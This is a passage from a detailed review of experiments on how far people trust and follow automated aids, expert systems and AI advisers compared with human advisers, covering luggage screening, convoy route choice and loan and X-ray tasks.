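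In their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues gave the favourable expectation a narrower name, "bias toward automation", and defined it as an initial expectation that automated aids will perform better than human operators. The name fits the estimates well because it describes a comparison and does not mention perfection. They distinguished this bias from automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka (1996) had coined for using automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful search and thought.

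Automation bias and a bias toward automation are easy to confuse, but they should produce different results in experiments with labels. With automation bias, a tired screener may accept whatever her aid reports because checking takes effort, without having any opinion about machines. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to use a human aid's decisions as a shortcut in the same way. If so, automation bias would raise dependence on both aids equally, whereas a bias toward automation should raise it only for the aid that people believe is a machine.

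### Comparing the aid with oneself

The title of the 2002 article refers to perceived utility, an explanation of dependence that the group had developed in the 2001 report. On this account, people compare how accurate they think the aid is with how accurate they think they are, and they use the aid if it seems better.

Two biases can distort this comparison. Before people have used an aid, the bias toward automation inflates their opinion of it, which encourages misuse. Self-serving bias, the tendency to overrate one's own abilities and contributions, inflates their opinion of themselves, which encourages disuse. Suppose a student expects 14 errors from the detector and 25 from herself, so she would choose the detector. After the session, she correctly believes that the detector made 30 errors, but she thinks she made 25 when she made 50. Her opinion of the detector has fallen by only eight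 percentage points, but she would now wrongly choose herself because she underestimates her own errors.

Perceived utility therefore explains much of the disuse without a perfect automation schema, but it explains less well why students disused the machine more than the human. If students overrate themselves equally in both groups, they should disuse the machine less for as long as they think more highly of it than of the human. Either their opinion of the machine must have dropped below their opinion of the human, which the schema would explain, or they must have had some reason unrelated to accuracy for relying on themselves.

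Researchers can test the idea with feedback, because accurate error counts should correct both kinds of mistake. According to the 2001 report, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce (2000) used the same task and found that disuse fell when they showed students the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the session, or both. This supports the claim that misjudged accuracy causes some disuse. But most of the students who knew that their aid was far better still chose themselves, so misjudgment cannot fully explain disuse. In addition to perceived utility, Dzindolet and colleagues included moral obligation and feelings of control in their account.

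Some support for perceived utility comes from Lee and Moray (1992, 1994), whose participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation. Their use of the automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own. But they rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after one of the subsystems failed. This stability is hard to reconcile with any theory in which trust collapses quickly after an error, although participants may have lost trust and not bothered to switch.

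In a flight simulation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people over-relied on automated monitoring whether it was right 87.5 per cent or only 56.25 per cent of the time, as long as its accuracy stayed constant. People who compared the automation carefully with themselves should have treated these two systems very differently. But the over-reliance occurred among participants who were also doing two other tasks by hand, and not among those who only had to monitor, so they may have been too busy to notice how poor the automation was. Perceived utility depends on what people perceive, so this result does not refute the account, but the account is hard to test without asking people how accurate they think an aid is.

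The companion experiment with the Fort Sill slides is harder to explain by perceived utility. Participants knew whether their detector was 60, 75 or 90 per cent accurate, yet they did not rely more on the more accurate detectors. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this by saying that an aid's accuracy affects its use only if it leads people to think the aid is better than they are. On that account, participants would have to believe either that they were more than 90 per cent accurate, in which case they should have ignored every detector, or that they were less than 60 per cent accurate, in which case they should have followed every detector. But the error rates calculated earlier suggest that they gave the detector some weight and often overruled it.

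People judging one slide at a time can combine the aid's answer with their own, so an aid that is less accurate than its user can still help. A student who is right on 80 per cent of slides alone could reach about 84 per cent by making ideal use of a detector that is right on 75 per cent, if its errors were independent of hers. Comparing accuracies directly makes more sense for the coupon choice, where students had to take either their own answers or the aid's.

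## What happened in luggage screening when both sources were called expert or novice?

The Fort Sill experiments compared a purpose-built detector with a fellow student, so students may have favoured the detector for its expertise rather than because it was a machine. Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997) had already found that participants trusted an expert system more than a novice human, but not more than a human expert.

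People who follow an expert system's advice may be responding to the word "expert" as much as to the computer. Dijkstra (1999) asked participants to decide the sentence in three law cases. They had an attorney's notes, which always contained the right answer, and an expert system, which always gave the wrong one. They followed the system too often. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, add that participants still preferred the system's advice after seeing it err, which is the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts. Spain (2009) points out in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* that Dijkstra did not vary the system's expertise. Without a mediocre system for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the deference came from the word "expert".

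In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction with Decision Support Systems*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) compared four advisers, labelled as an expert human, a novice human, an expert machine and a novice machine. In the first study, participants rated the advisers from written descriptions alone. In the second, participants received advice while searching X-ray images of luggage. Madhavan's 2005 dissertation has almost the same title and appears to describe the same two studies, so the two works should count as one body of evidence.

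### What makes a machine a novice?

Madhavan explains in the 2014 paper *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that, for machines, "novice" meant newly developed and "expert" meant tried and true.

Spain used a similar technique with military radar images, and the wording shows how much information such a description can contain. The novice aid, "Contrast Detector", was made by a small technical college in the Midwest. It had a limited database, its algorithms were "relatively ineffective in their attempts to detect enemy targets", and it had performed below the standard for such systems in recent tests. The expert aid, "Super Contrast Detector", was made by the nation's top military research firm. It had an extensive database and highly effective algorithms, and it had set the standard in tests. Twenty people checked that the two texts were comparable in language, grammar and length. Before starting, participants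 had to answer every question about their system correctly.

These descriptions tell participants how well each system works. A participant who expects few errors from the "super" detector may believe the experimenter without having any view about machines in general. If she loses confidence after a run of errors, that may be because the errors contradicted what she was told. To link the loss to machines in particular, an experiment also needs a human expert who is described as favorably and performs as poorly, and Madhavan and Wiegmann included such a group.

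The human and machine novices are harder to match than the two experts. A human beginner may have no skill at the task, whereas engineers have presumably tested a new scanner before anyone installs it. People who follow a novice machine more than a novice human may therefore be sensibly guessing that new products make fewer errors than new employees. An experimenter could check this by asking participants how many errors they expect from each novice, then rewriting the descriptions until the two estimates agree.

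### Ratings before any advice

In the first study, participants rated the machine as more reliable than the human, whether both were called novices or both were called experts. They trusted the novice machine more than the novice human, but trusted the expert human more than the expert machine.

Participants still rated the machine as more reliable than a human expert, which answers the main objection to the Fort Sill estimates. The ratings support the claim that people expect less accuracy from a human than from a machine doing the same job, but not that they expect the machine to be nearly perfect.

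The trust ratings are consistent with the finding by Lerch and colleagues. People seem to want something besides accuracy from an expert, perhaps the ability to handle an unusual case or take responsibility for a mistake. *Who's the real expert here?*, a later route-planning study that described its advisers in a similar way, also reports a bias towards trusting the human.

### Two hundred bags

In the second study, each participant judged 200 images and had to stop the bags that contained contraband. The adviser was right 90 per cent of the time for some participants and 70 per cent for others, which meant about 20 or 60 errors. The study combined two sources, two pedigrees (expert or novice) and two levels of accuracy, making eight conditions.

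The table shows which source came out ahead on each measure in the two studies.

| | Two novices | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability before use | Machine | Machine |
| Trust before use | Machine | Human |
| Dependence during the task | Machine | Human, when the advice was 70% accurate |
| Trust after use | Machine | Machine |

In the screening study, participants depended more on the novice machine than on the novice human, but errors by the expert machine led them to comply with it and rely on it less than on the expert human. This reversal was statistically significant, but it could be large or small because Madhavan's abstract doesn't give effect sizes.

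The number of errors seems to have mattered, since Madhavan and Wiegmann report the drop for the advisers that were 70 per cent accurate. Participants' trust ratings before use suggest that they preferred human experts from the start, but if that preference alone explained the result, the human expert should also have led when the advice was 90 per cent accurate.

The novice results are hard to explain with the perfect automation schema. If people believe that machines in general hardly ever err, 60 errors should have shocked them in a new machine too, and the novice machine should have lost its lead over the novice human, but it didn't. Perhaps describing the aid as new and unproven had already cancelled the belief. If so, the belief is easy to remove, and the expert machine was hurt by falling short of a specific claim about its quality.

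### Did the expert machine's lead fade or reverse?

Spain reports that, with the two machines that were 70 per cent accurate, participants at first complied more with the expert machine than with the novice machine because of what they had read. The difference shrank as they saw how accurate their aid was, and by the end they complied more with the novice machine.

In a simulated warehouse task, Mayer (2008) told participants that an automated management system was likely to perform well, poorly or to an ordinary standard. Those with high expectations depended on it more than those with low ones, but only in the first session. Such fading alone would be ordinary learning, because any two different expectations would converge in this way, even if neither was close to perfection. Spain, however, treats it as a breakdown of the perfect automation schema.

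A reversal is harder to explain, because equally good records should at most remove the expert machine's advantage. Participants seem to have compared each machine's record with what they had been led to expect, so 60 errors disappointed them from an expert but were tolerable from a novice. Their reliability estimates fit this explanation. At 70 per cent accuracy they thought the novice machine was more reliable than the expert machine, and at 90 per cent they thought the opposite.

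The result at 90 per cent also counts against an all-or-none belief about machines. The expert machine made about 20 errors, each of which would have given someone with that belief a reason to conclude that it was broken, yet participants still rated it above the novice. A moderate expectation fits this result better. The Fort Sill students had predicted that their detector would make about 14 errors in 200 trials. For someone with that expectation, 20 errors would be slightly disappointing and 60 would be a serious failure.

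Spain concludes that participants forgave novice errors more readily than expert errors. In the 2014 paper, Madhavan cites a 2007 review with Wiegmann and offers a different account, in which operators with a newly developed aid expected too little of new technology and so were probably more sensitive to its "easy" errors, where the aid missed a target that the operator readily saw. Both could be true if low expectations make people quicker to notice a blunder but less upset by a long record of mistakes. An experiment could test between the two accounts by using an aid that made only a few, very obvious errors. If participants' compliance then fell more with the novice machine than with the expert one, the result would favor Madhavan's account.

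This time course covers only the two machines. Without the same curves for the two humans, it is unclear whether errors explain all of the later gap between the expert machine and the expert human.

### More trust, less dependence

After the screening task, participants trusted the machines more than the humans, whether the sources were called expert or novice, although they had followed the expert machine less than the expert human when the advice was poor. The trust ratings therefore contradict the stronger version of the claim about errors, that errors leave machines less trusted than humans. Participants trusted the expert machine less than the expert human in the first study but more in the second. The two studies measured trust in different circumstances, so this difference may not reflect a change in any one participant's trust, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if errors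 damaged trust in machines more than trust in humans.

One explanation is that participants followed the adviser they thought accurate, whatever their general trust in it. Madhavan found that perceived reliability after the task, like dependence, varied with the combination of source and pedigree. A screener deciding about a bag needs to know whether the report is likely to be right, but a question about trust covers more than that. Lee and See (2004), whose framework Spain adopts, distinguish three bases for trust in an automated system: how well it performs, how it works and what it is for. A screener may be confident that a scanner has an honest purpose and a sound method, and still doubt that it can find a knife in a crowded bag.

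Politeness may also play a part, because overruling a human expert can feel more presumptuous than overruling a machine. Participants might therefore have gone along with the human expert even if they trusted a machine more. This would explain, without a perfect automation schema, why the human led only when both sources were called experts, since few people feel presumptuous about overruling a beginner. It would also explain why the difference appeared with the poorer advice, when participants had more reason to overrule their adviser. An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that the human expert would never learn of their answers.

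Timing could add to the discrepancy. Dependence builds up over 200 decisions, some made before the participant has seen many errors, whereas a questionnaire at the end records a single overall impression. Compliance with the expert machine changed direction during the session, which neither a final rating nor an average over all trials would show.

### The expert label when images are poor

Spain dealt with the timing problem by asking participants after every piece of advice to rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. The 115 students searched simulated radar images, about half of which contained an enemy soldier or vehicle. Enemy objects faced left and friendly ones faced right. Each student worked with either the novice or the expert aid for three sessions. On different trials the aid gave advice with 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence, or gave no advice, and the images were either clear or degraded.

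Both the aid's described expertise and its confidence affected trust, compliance and detection, particularly when the images were poor. Students with the expert aid also raised more false alarms, which suggests they had a lower criterion for reporting a target.

The contingent criterion rule predicts that a difference in how accurate people think the aid is will matter more when images are blurred, because the criterion shifts by ln(L)/d' after each report and blurring lowers people's own d'. Suppose one observer believes her aid is 90 per cent accurate (L = 9) and another believes hers is 70 per cent accurate (L ≈ 2.3). After a "present" report, their criteria should differ by about 0.45 if each has a d' of 3, but by about 1.35 if each has a d' of 1. A strong effect of the expert label on blurred images therefore does not show that people have stopped using their own judgment.

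The confidence ratings are better evidence of a mistake. If an aid gives only a 25 per cent confidence rating that a target is present, a sensible user will trust the rating and lean towards "absent". Spain found that students instead seemed to treat confidence as a sign of the aid's general ability, much as people judge a hesitant human adviser, and this led to inappropriate trust when confidence was low.

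Before a luggage-screening task, participants in Merritt and Ilgen (2008) read that their automated system was either accurate, predictable and dependable, or inaccurate and prone to breakdowns. The characteristics they perceived in the system influenced their trust more than its actual characteristics did, and their trust predicted how often they used it. Neither this experiment nor Spain's included a human adviser, so both show that a description can change people's trust in a machine, but not that people treat machines differently from human advisers.

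### A new scanner with and without an introduction

In the 2014 experiment, Madhavan told one group of students only that an automated system would help them. The other group read a description of how the system had been developed and what it did, based on the one in the earlier luggage study. They also read that the system was new and had not yet established its credibility.

The 40 students each judged 400 X-ray images, a fifth of which contained a knife. Each image appeared for four seconds, followed by the system's diagnosis as text. The student then answered, and the computer showed whether the answer was right. The system was 70 per cent accurate for one half of the session and 90 per cent for the other, in an order that varied between students. After each half, students completed the 12-item System Trust Scale.

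Students who had read about the system trusted it more (mean 6.90) than those who had not (5.59). Accuracy had a somewhat smaller effect on trust, with means of 6.72 for the 90 per cent system and 5.77 for the 70 per cent one. When the system was 70 per cent accurate, the informed group relied on 74 per cent of its "no knife" reports and the uninformed group relied on 63 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, the information made no significant difference to reliance.

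The evidence on compliance is weaker. Students with information complied with 62 per cent of "knife" reports and those without it with 55 per cent. Madhavan calls this difference significant, but its p value is .07 and the paper's threshold is .05. The compliance figures are also inconsistent. They average 61 per cent over the two levels of accuracy but 58.5 per cent over the two groups, and with groups of equal size these averages should match, as they do for trust.

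Because knives were rare, the system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far students should have followed each kind of report. Suppose that a fifth of the images in each half contained a knife, and that the system was 70 per cent accurate both on images with knives and on those without. In 200 images, it would correctly report 28 of the 40 knives but also flag 48 of the 160 harmless bags, so most of its "knife" reports would be wrong.

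| System's accuracy | "Knife" reports that were right | Compliance | "No knife" reports that were right | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 57% | 90% | 68% |
| 90% | 69% | 65% | 97% | 85% |

On these assumptions, students complied with about 43 of the less accurate system's 76 "knife" reports. Only 28 of the 76 were correct, so the students must have stopped at least 15 harmless bags. They also overruled about 40 of its 124 "no knife" reports, although only 12 of the 124 were wrong. They gave too much weight to the "knife" reports and too little to the "no knife" reports, and no single belief about the system's overall accuracy would explain both. Perhaps they thought that a missed knife would be worse than an unnecessary search.

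*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* reports that professional airport screeners complied less with a system's alarms when a smaller share of them was correct. When the system raised false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless bags and only 30 per cent of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult targets. The type of error also matters when comparing expert and novice advisers. Sixty errors could be mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and a screener who loses faith in an adviser's "target" reports may have correctly learned that those reports are often wrong.

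Madhavan concludes that information led to more appropriate use of the new system. That is plausible for reliance, because students trusted the "no knife" reports less than they should have. The extra compliance, if real, could have helped or hurt, depending on how much of it was in response to true alarms.

Students who were told nothing about the system trusted it less than those who knew it was unproven, which seems at first to contradict the perfect automation schema. Under the schema, people who know only that an aid is automated should fall back on a general belief that machines are nearly perfect, so the uninformed group should have trusted the system at least as much. But students first rated their trust after 200 images, so the uninformed group could have started with very high expectations and lost trust as the errors mounted, while the warning that the system was new protected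 the informed group from disappointment. Alternatively, the uninformed group may never have expected much from a system that nobody had explained to them. Madhavan leans towards a third explanation, that knowing what the system did gave students a sense of understanding and control.

Ratings taken before the first image and compliance over the first few bags would help to decide between these explanations. If the uninformed students began with more trust than the informed ones and later had less, that would support the schema. If they trusted the system less from the first bag, a short account of how a machine works would have raised trust more than any general faith in automation did.

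## Whom do people follow when a human and a machine disagree?

In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course, and the automated systems on board told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but an air traffic controller told the second to descend too. He followed the controller rather than his automated system, and the planes collided. Pearson and colleagues cite this case as a reason to study people who have a human and an automated adviser at the same time. Participants in the Fort Sill and luggage experiments had only one adviser each, so they never faced this choice.

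If people hold the perfect automation schema, they should usually side with the machine until they see it make a mistake. The second pilot obeyed the controller instead, but he may have done so because of the controller's authority, regardless of which source he thought was more accurate.

### The Convoy Leader task

Several experiments on this question use Convoy Leader, a computer task in which the participant chooses a route for a convoy. A map shows enemy zones and the sites of past roadside bombs, and a local expert gives more information by video, audio or text chat. Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2009) described the task in *Trust and decision-making* as a platform for military research on trust.

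Pearson and colleagues' version has three routes through a hostile city. On the map, one route has the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it, but the map does not name a best route. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommends a different route, using information he has gathered separately. Neither source supports the third route.

The two sources here differ in much more than their labels, unlike those in the label experiments described earlier. The officer gives explicit spoken advice, while the participant must draw her own conclusion from the evidence on the map. She can count the bomb sites herself, but she cannot check what the officer knows. If she takes the map's route, she may be trusting a machine or her own reading of a map. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was "not true automation", since it did not take over any of the task.

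A cleaner test would present both recommendations in the same written form and swap the labels. Half the participants would read that route A came from an officer and route B from a computer program, and the other half the reverse. If 70 per cent chose route A when the officer recommended it and 50 per cent when the program did, the labels would account for the 20-point difference.

### Does danger favour the machine or the human?

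Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, had 40 participants choose routes in scenarios of low, moderate and high risk. Participants followed the human less often when the risk was high, although their stated intentions to rely on the human and on the automation did not differ. Lyons and Stokes thought the choices suggested that people relied more on the automation in dangerous situations. That would fit the schema, since someone who thinks machines almost never make mistakes has the most reason to use one when a mistake could be fatal.

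A simpler explanation is that the high-risk scenarios may also have given participants more evidence from the map. In the 2009 description of the task, the researchers vary the risk by changing the number of bombs and the position of enemy forces, both of which the map displays, and they may have done the same in the later experiment. Someone who sees nine bomb sites on the officer's route has a better reason to reject his advice than someone who sees one, whatever she believes about machines.

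Pearson and colleagues also questioned whether the human's advice was consistent across scenarios, and considered 40 participants too few. Their own experiment had 126 undergraduates, who each made a single decision. They published it in two conference proceedings in 2016. The second paper, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues), describes the same students and is not a replication.

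After choosing a route, the students rated their trust in each source, the risk and their workload. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer somewhat more, but perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. With general trustingness held constant, a student whose risk rating was one standard deviation above average trusted the officer about a fifth of a standard deviation more (β = .23 in one account and .20 in the other). Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (β = −.25 and −.23). General trustingness, measured before the task, predicted trust in both sources better than risk or workload did.

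These results seem to contradict those of Lyons and Stokes, who changed the danger and recorded which advice people followed. Pearson and colleagues instead measured how dangerous the situation seemed to each student and how much she trusted each source. They asked about risk only after the student had heard the officer, so finding him convincing may have made her both trust him and worry about the route.

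The workload result also has more than one possible explanation. Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether the tool was trustworthy took effort that busy students could not spare. Alternatively, students who found the map hard to read might have reported a higher workload and trusted it less for that reason. The workload questionnaire also had a reliability of only .49, meaning that students' answers were not very consistent across its items.

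Trust in the officer and trust in the map cannot be compared directly, because the students rated them on different questionnaires. The one for the officer had statements such as "I feel very confident about the human's skills", and the one for the map had statements such as "I am wary of the system". A higher score for the officer might only show that people agree more readily with statements like the first.

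The choice of route directly compares the two sources. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a moderate preference for either source, because even a split of 58 to 42 per cent among all 126 students, with nobody taking the third route, would not have been significant. The result does count against a strong and widely shared preference for the map. Neither perceived risk nor workload predicted which source a student followed, although both had predicted trust.

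### The route that neither source recommended

Participants could reject both advisers by taking the third route. *Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students, apparently the same ones, with 29 members of US special operations forces whose average age was 38. A significantly larger share of the soldiers took the third route (p = .011). The students followed the map and the officer somewhat more often than the soldiers did, but neither difference was significant. The soldiers also rated the task as less risky and less demanding.

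Suppose that one of the three routes is safest, and that an adviser who errs is equally likely to pick either of the other two. If the advisers err independently and disagree, the third route is the best bet only when the participant thinks that each of them is right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probably few soldiers thought so poorly of both sources. Those who chose the third route more likely drew on their own training and reading of the map.

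The third route also weakens the inference that Lyons and Stokes drew, because participants who stopped following the human may have chosen that route rather than the machine's.

### When the advisers have different expertise

*Who's the real expert here?* reports a similar convoy task that also varied each adviser's expertise, using descriptions like those in Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage experiments. Participants were biased towards trusting the human, and this bias reversed only when the automated adviser had far greater expertise than the human.

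In this design, 200 participants each made eight route decisions and received conflicting advice on two of them. Two publications from 2019 report the finding, with matching tasks, manipulations and results. Neither establishes that the two groups of participants were separate, so it is safer to treat the publications as one piece of evidence than as a finding and its replication.

The reversal gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. With two levels of expertise, the machine has its greatest advantage when it is the expert and the human is a novice. If people follow the machine in that case but follow the human when their expertise is equal, they favor humans over machines, but less strongly than they favor experts over novices. Most people would also follow an expert human over a novice one, so the reversal does not require any special faith in machines.

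The bias towards the human is harder to reconcile with the schema. In the luggage experiments people trusted the novice machine more than the novice human, but in the convoy task they leaned towards the human even when the two had similar expertise. A general belief that machines outperform people should apply to route planning as well as to luggage screening. The difference may be due to the task, since people might expect a scanner to be good at finding a knife but doubt that a program can anticipate what insurgents will do. If so, their beliefs about machines depend on the job.

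Convoy participants may also have trusted the human more while expecting the machine to be more accurate, as people did with the two experts before the luggage task. To find out, researchers would have to ask the participants how often they expected each adviser to choose the safest route.

### Two advisers for one X-ray

Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, applied the two-adviser design to X-ray screening. Participants received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another human, and they underused both.

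Disagreement between the advisers could explain some of this. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people give less weight to human advisers whose estimates differ, but researchers have not yet done enough studies in which the advisers include both humans and AI.

A screener can be right to give conflicting advice less weight. Suppose her two advisers report only "present" or "absent" and err independently. If they are equally accurate and disagree, their reports cancel out, and she should judge the image as if she had no advice. If she expects the machine to be 93 per cent accurate and the human 77 per cent, as the Fort Sill students did, the machine's report should still outweigh the human's. But the likelihood ratio falls from 13.3 to about 4 (13.3 divided by 3.3), so she should give the machine's report only as much weight as one from a lone aid that was 80 per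 cent accurate. When the two agree, the ratios multiply to about 44, and she should almost always follow them. Ignoring the advisers is therefore a much more serious mistake when they agree than when they disagree.

With yes-or-no reports, a screener also has no equivalent of the third route. If one adviser reports a weapon and the other does not, her answer will match one of them even if she ignored both. A researcher who counts such matches as dependence will always find that she depended on one of the advisers. To avoid this, the researcher could record the screener's answer before she sees the advice and check whether she changes it.

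Merritt and colleagues also measured how much participants liked and trusted each adviser. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the automation more than the human relied on it relatively more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted which adviser they relied on. In the convoy task with varied expertise, by contrast, trust strongly predicted choice.

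A participant may follow an automated aid because they find it pleasant to work with, or because they prefer not to take orders from a stranger, rather than because they expect it to be accurate. If such feelings influence early choices, siding with the machine at the start of a session is weak evidence that the participant expects it to be nearly perfect.

### Choosing a source and following its advice

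Unlike detection, a choice among three routes also gives researchers no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so they cannot calculate d' or a criterion. The distinction between compliance and reliance does not apply, because the advice never includes a report of "no target" that students could rely on. Pearson and colleagues also did not have students choose a route without advice, so their results do not show how many would have taken the map's route or the officer's anyway.

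A choice between sources also shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. The table shows how likely a participant should think each route is to be the safest when the officer and the tool disagree, if she expects the officer to be right 77 per cent of the time. It uses the same assumptions as the calculation about the third route.

| Expected accuracy of the tool | Officer's route | Tool's route | Third route |
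|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| 78% | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| 93% | 20% | 78% | 3% |
| 99% | 3% | 96% | under 1% |

In the last three rows, she should choose the tool's route whether she thinks the tool is slightly better than the officer or almost perfect. The students in the 2016 experiment also made only one decision, so their choices cannot show how they would have reacted to an error.

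Measuring how far people follow each source better shows the size of a preference. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received 163 pounds as advice and guessed again. The researchers measured how much of the distance between the first guess and the advice each participant moved. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then 153 had moved 50 per cent of the way. On average, participants moved 50 per cent of the way when the advice came from an algorithm and 35 per cent when it came from another participant.

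A third group chose which of the two sources to hear from, and 39 of its 52 members chose the algorithm. That is three times as many as chose the human, but the algorithm's advice moved people only 15 percentage points further than the human's did. Someone who thought the algorithm was nearly perfect should have moved almost all the way to its estimate, but the average participant moved halfway. The third group also chose before seeing any advice, so its members never had to settle a disagreement.

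Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. How far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them mattered more.

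The choice of measure may determine whether the schema appears to be true. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets describe two groups of earlier studies. In the first, people predicted an outcome from a set of cues. They preferred algorithmic forecasts until they received feedback on the outcomes, then preferred human ones, as the schema would predict if the feedback exposed the algorithm's errors. In the second, people predicted the next values in a series, and the pattern was the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suggest that the reversal could be due to a difference in measures, because the first group of studies asked people which source they preferred, while the second measured how far they took each source's advice.

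## Does the pattern hold when the machine is called AI?

The older experiments used detectors, scanners and expert systems. People might expect more of a machine called "AI" because an AI can learn from new cases, or they might expect less because they have heard of chatbots that invent facts.

Much of the evidence comes from a group of psychologists in Berlin. Rieger and colleagues designed their X-ray experiment, which used AI, expert and novice labels, to find out why older studies supported the perfect automation schema while newer ones contradicted it. The newer studies included three online experiments that members of the group had published in 2022.

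### Loans, X-rays and a chemical plant

The 2022 experiments compared an AI with an experienced human colleague and with a decision support system, meaning established software that follows a fixed algorithm. The researchers expected the perfect automation schema to be stronger for the AI than for the decision support system, because people might see a system that keeps learning as more of an expert.

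Each experiment had 300 participants, divided equally between the three advisers. They read that the AI was an innovative technology based on deep neural networks, that the decision support system was well established, or that the colleague had handled many previous cases. All read that their adviser was more than 90 per cent reliable. For each of ten decisions, they looked at a case for five seconds, saw the adviser's recommendation and entered their own answer. All the recommendations were correct except the seventh, which was obviously wrong for half the participants.

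In the first experiment, participants decided how much to lend to fictional applicants, and the wrong recommendation was to grant a full loan to someone with no job and large debts. In the second, they estimated what percentage of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant. The wrong recommendation was 8 per cent, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The third experiment used the same percentages, but participants estimated the share of reactive particles in containers at a chemical plant. The group added this version because the first two showed personal details of the applicant or patient, which might have made a human adviser seem more suitable.

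After the tenth decision, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100.

| Task | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human significantly more than either machine in all three tasks. They trusted the AI least in the two image tasks, which is surprising because people might expect a machine to analyse images well. The researchers suggest that the stakes mattered, since a misread X-ray is more dangerous than a bad loan.

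The descriptions also presented the AI as innovative and the software as established. By the standard of the luggage experiments, that made the AI closer to a novice machine and the software closer to an expert one. But participants trusted the software hardly more than the AI, so the AI's newness cannot explain why they trusted both machines less than the human.

The wrong recommendation significantly reduced trust in the X-ray and chemical tasks, while the reduction in the loan task narrowly missed significance. In the loan and X-ray tasks, participants were no more forgiving of the human than of the machines. This is a fairly weak test of the claim that errors reduce trust in machines more than trust in humans, because participants rated their trust only after three further correct recommendations. Trust in the AI could have fallen sharply after the seventh decision and partly recovered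 by the tenth.

The group also excluded 77 participants who had copied the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, about a sixth of those who received one. They may have been inattentive or trusted their adviser too much, and there was no way to tell which from the experiment. Some of them may have held the perfect automation schema. Excluding them probably doesn't explain why participants trusted the human more, though, because participants did so again when the group repeated the X-ray task with only correct recommendations.

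### Trust without a belief in greater accuracy

In the loan task, participants rated the three advisers about equally reliable and followed their recommendations about equally closely, but trusted the human more. Their greater trust therefore does not show that they expected the human to make fewer errors.

They may have been thinking about responsibility instead. The group asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the adviser took responsibility for its actions. In the X-ray task the human scored 5.1, the AI 2.7 and the decision support system 3.0, and the human also scored highest in the other two tasks. Participants in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) gave similar reasons for trusting information labelled as human. One said that human professionals "have moral and professional obligations about not giving misinformation".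 Others considered accuracy but disagreed about what the AI label implied. One trusted AI less because it had learned from unreliable sources online, while another thought it could draw on more databases than a single expert could.

The reliability ratings also make it unlikely that most participants thought the machines were nearly perfect. Across the three advisers, the average rating was about 85 per cent for loans, 77 per cent for X-rays and 75 per cent for the chemical plant, although every adviser had been right at least nine times in ten. If the two groups with machine advisers had averaged 99 per cent in the X-ray task, the group with a human adviser would have had to average about 33 per cent to bring the overall figure down to 77. Such a low rating is hard to believe, because that group rated its trust in the human at 83 out of 100. However, participants gave the reliability ratings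 after the task, so they could have started with higher expectations. They also received no feedback on the ten decisions, so they had to judge for themselves whether the advice was right.

### Working with an adviser and being judged by one

The group then asked participants to imagine being judged themselves and to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), whether they would want such an adviser as their only judge. On this measure, the human's advantage disappeared or reversed.

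For a loan decision, the AI scored 3.7 and the decision support system 3.9, compared with 2.8 for the human. For an X-ray, people preferred the decision support system (3.1) to the human (2.2), but the AI (2.4) did no better than the human. In the chemical plant version, participants imagined living near a permanent storage site for the containers. They preferred the AI (3.3) to the human (2.4). The decision support system (3.0) did not differ significantly from either.

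All of these averages are below 4, the middle of the scale. Participants did not want a machine alone to judge them, but they often objected to it less than to a human alone. A loan applicant, for example, might reasonably want a second opinion if the only alternative is a single bank employee who is biased against them.

The group's explanation is that people being assessed value objectivity and consistency, which they associate with machines and which a machine can have without being accurate. The reversal is hard to reconcile with any theory in which one general belief about machines drives people's preferences. Someone who believes that machines almost never err should favour them as both advisers and judges, and someone who generally distrusts machines should favour them in neither role.

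The loan and medical decisions in these experiments were hypothetical, as was the question about being judged. Participants received £1.40 for about ten minutes' work, so they had little at stake when they reported trusting a human more. The ratings are reasonable evidence of people's attitudes towards the labels, but weaker evidence of whose advice they would follow at work. In the loan task, where the group reports both measures, the label affected trust but had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice.

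### Adding a novice

The human in the 2022 experiments was an experienced colleague, while in the Fort Sill experiments it was a previous participant. This difference could explain the conflicting results even if people thought equally well of the machine in both cases. Rieger and colleagues tested this by including both an expert and a novice human in their later X-ray experiment.

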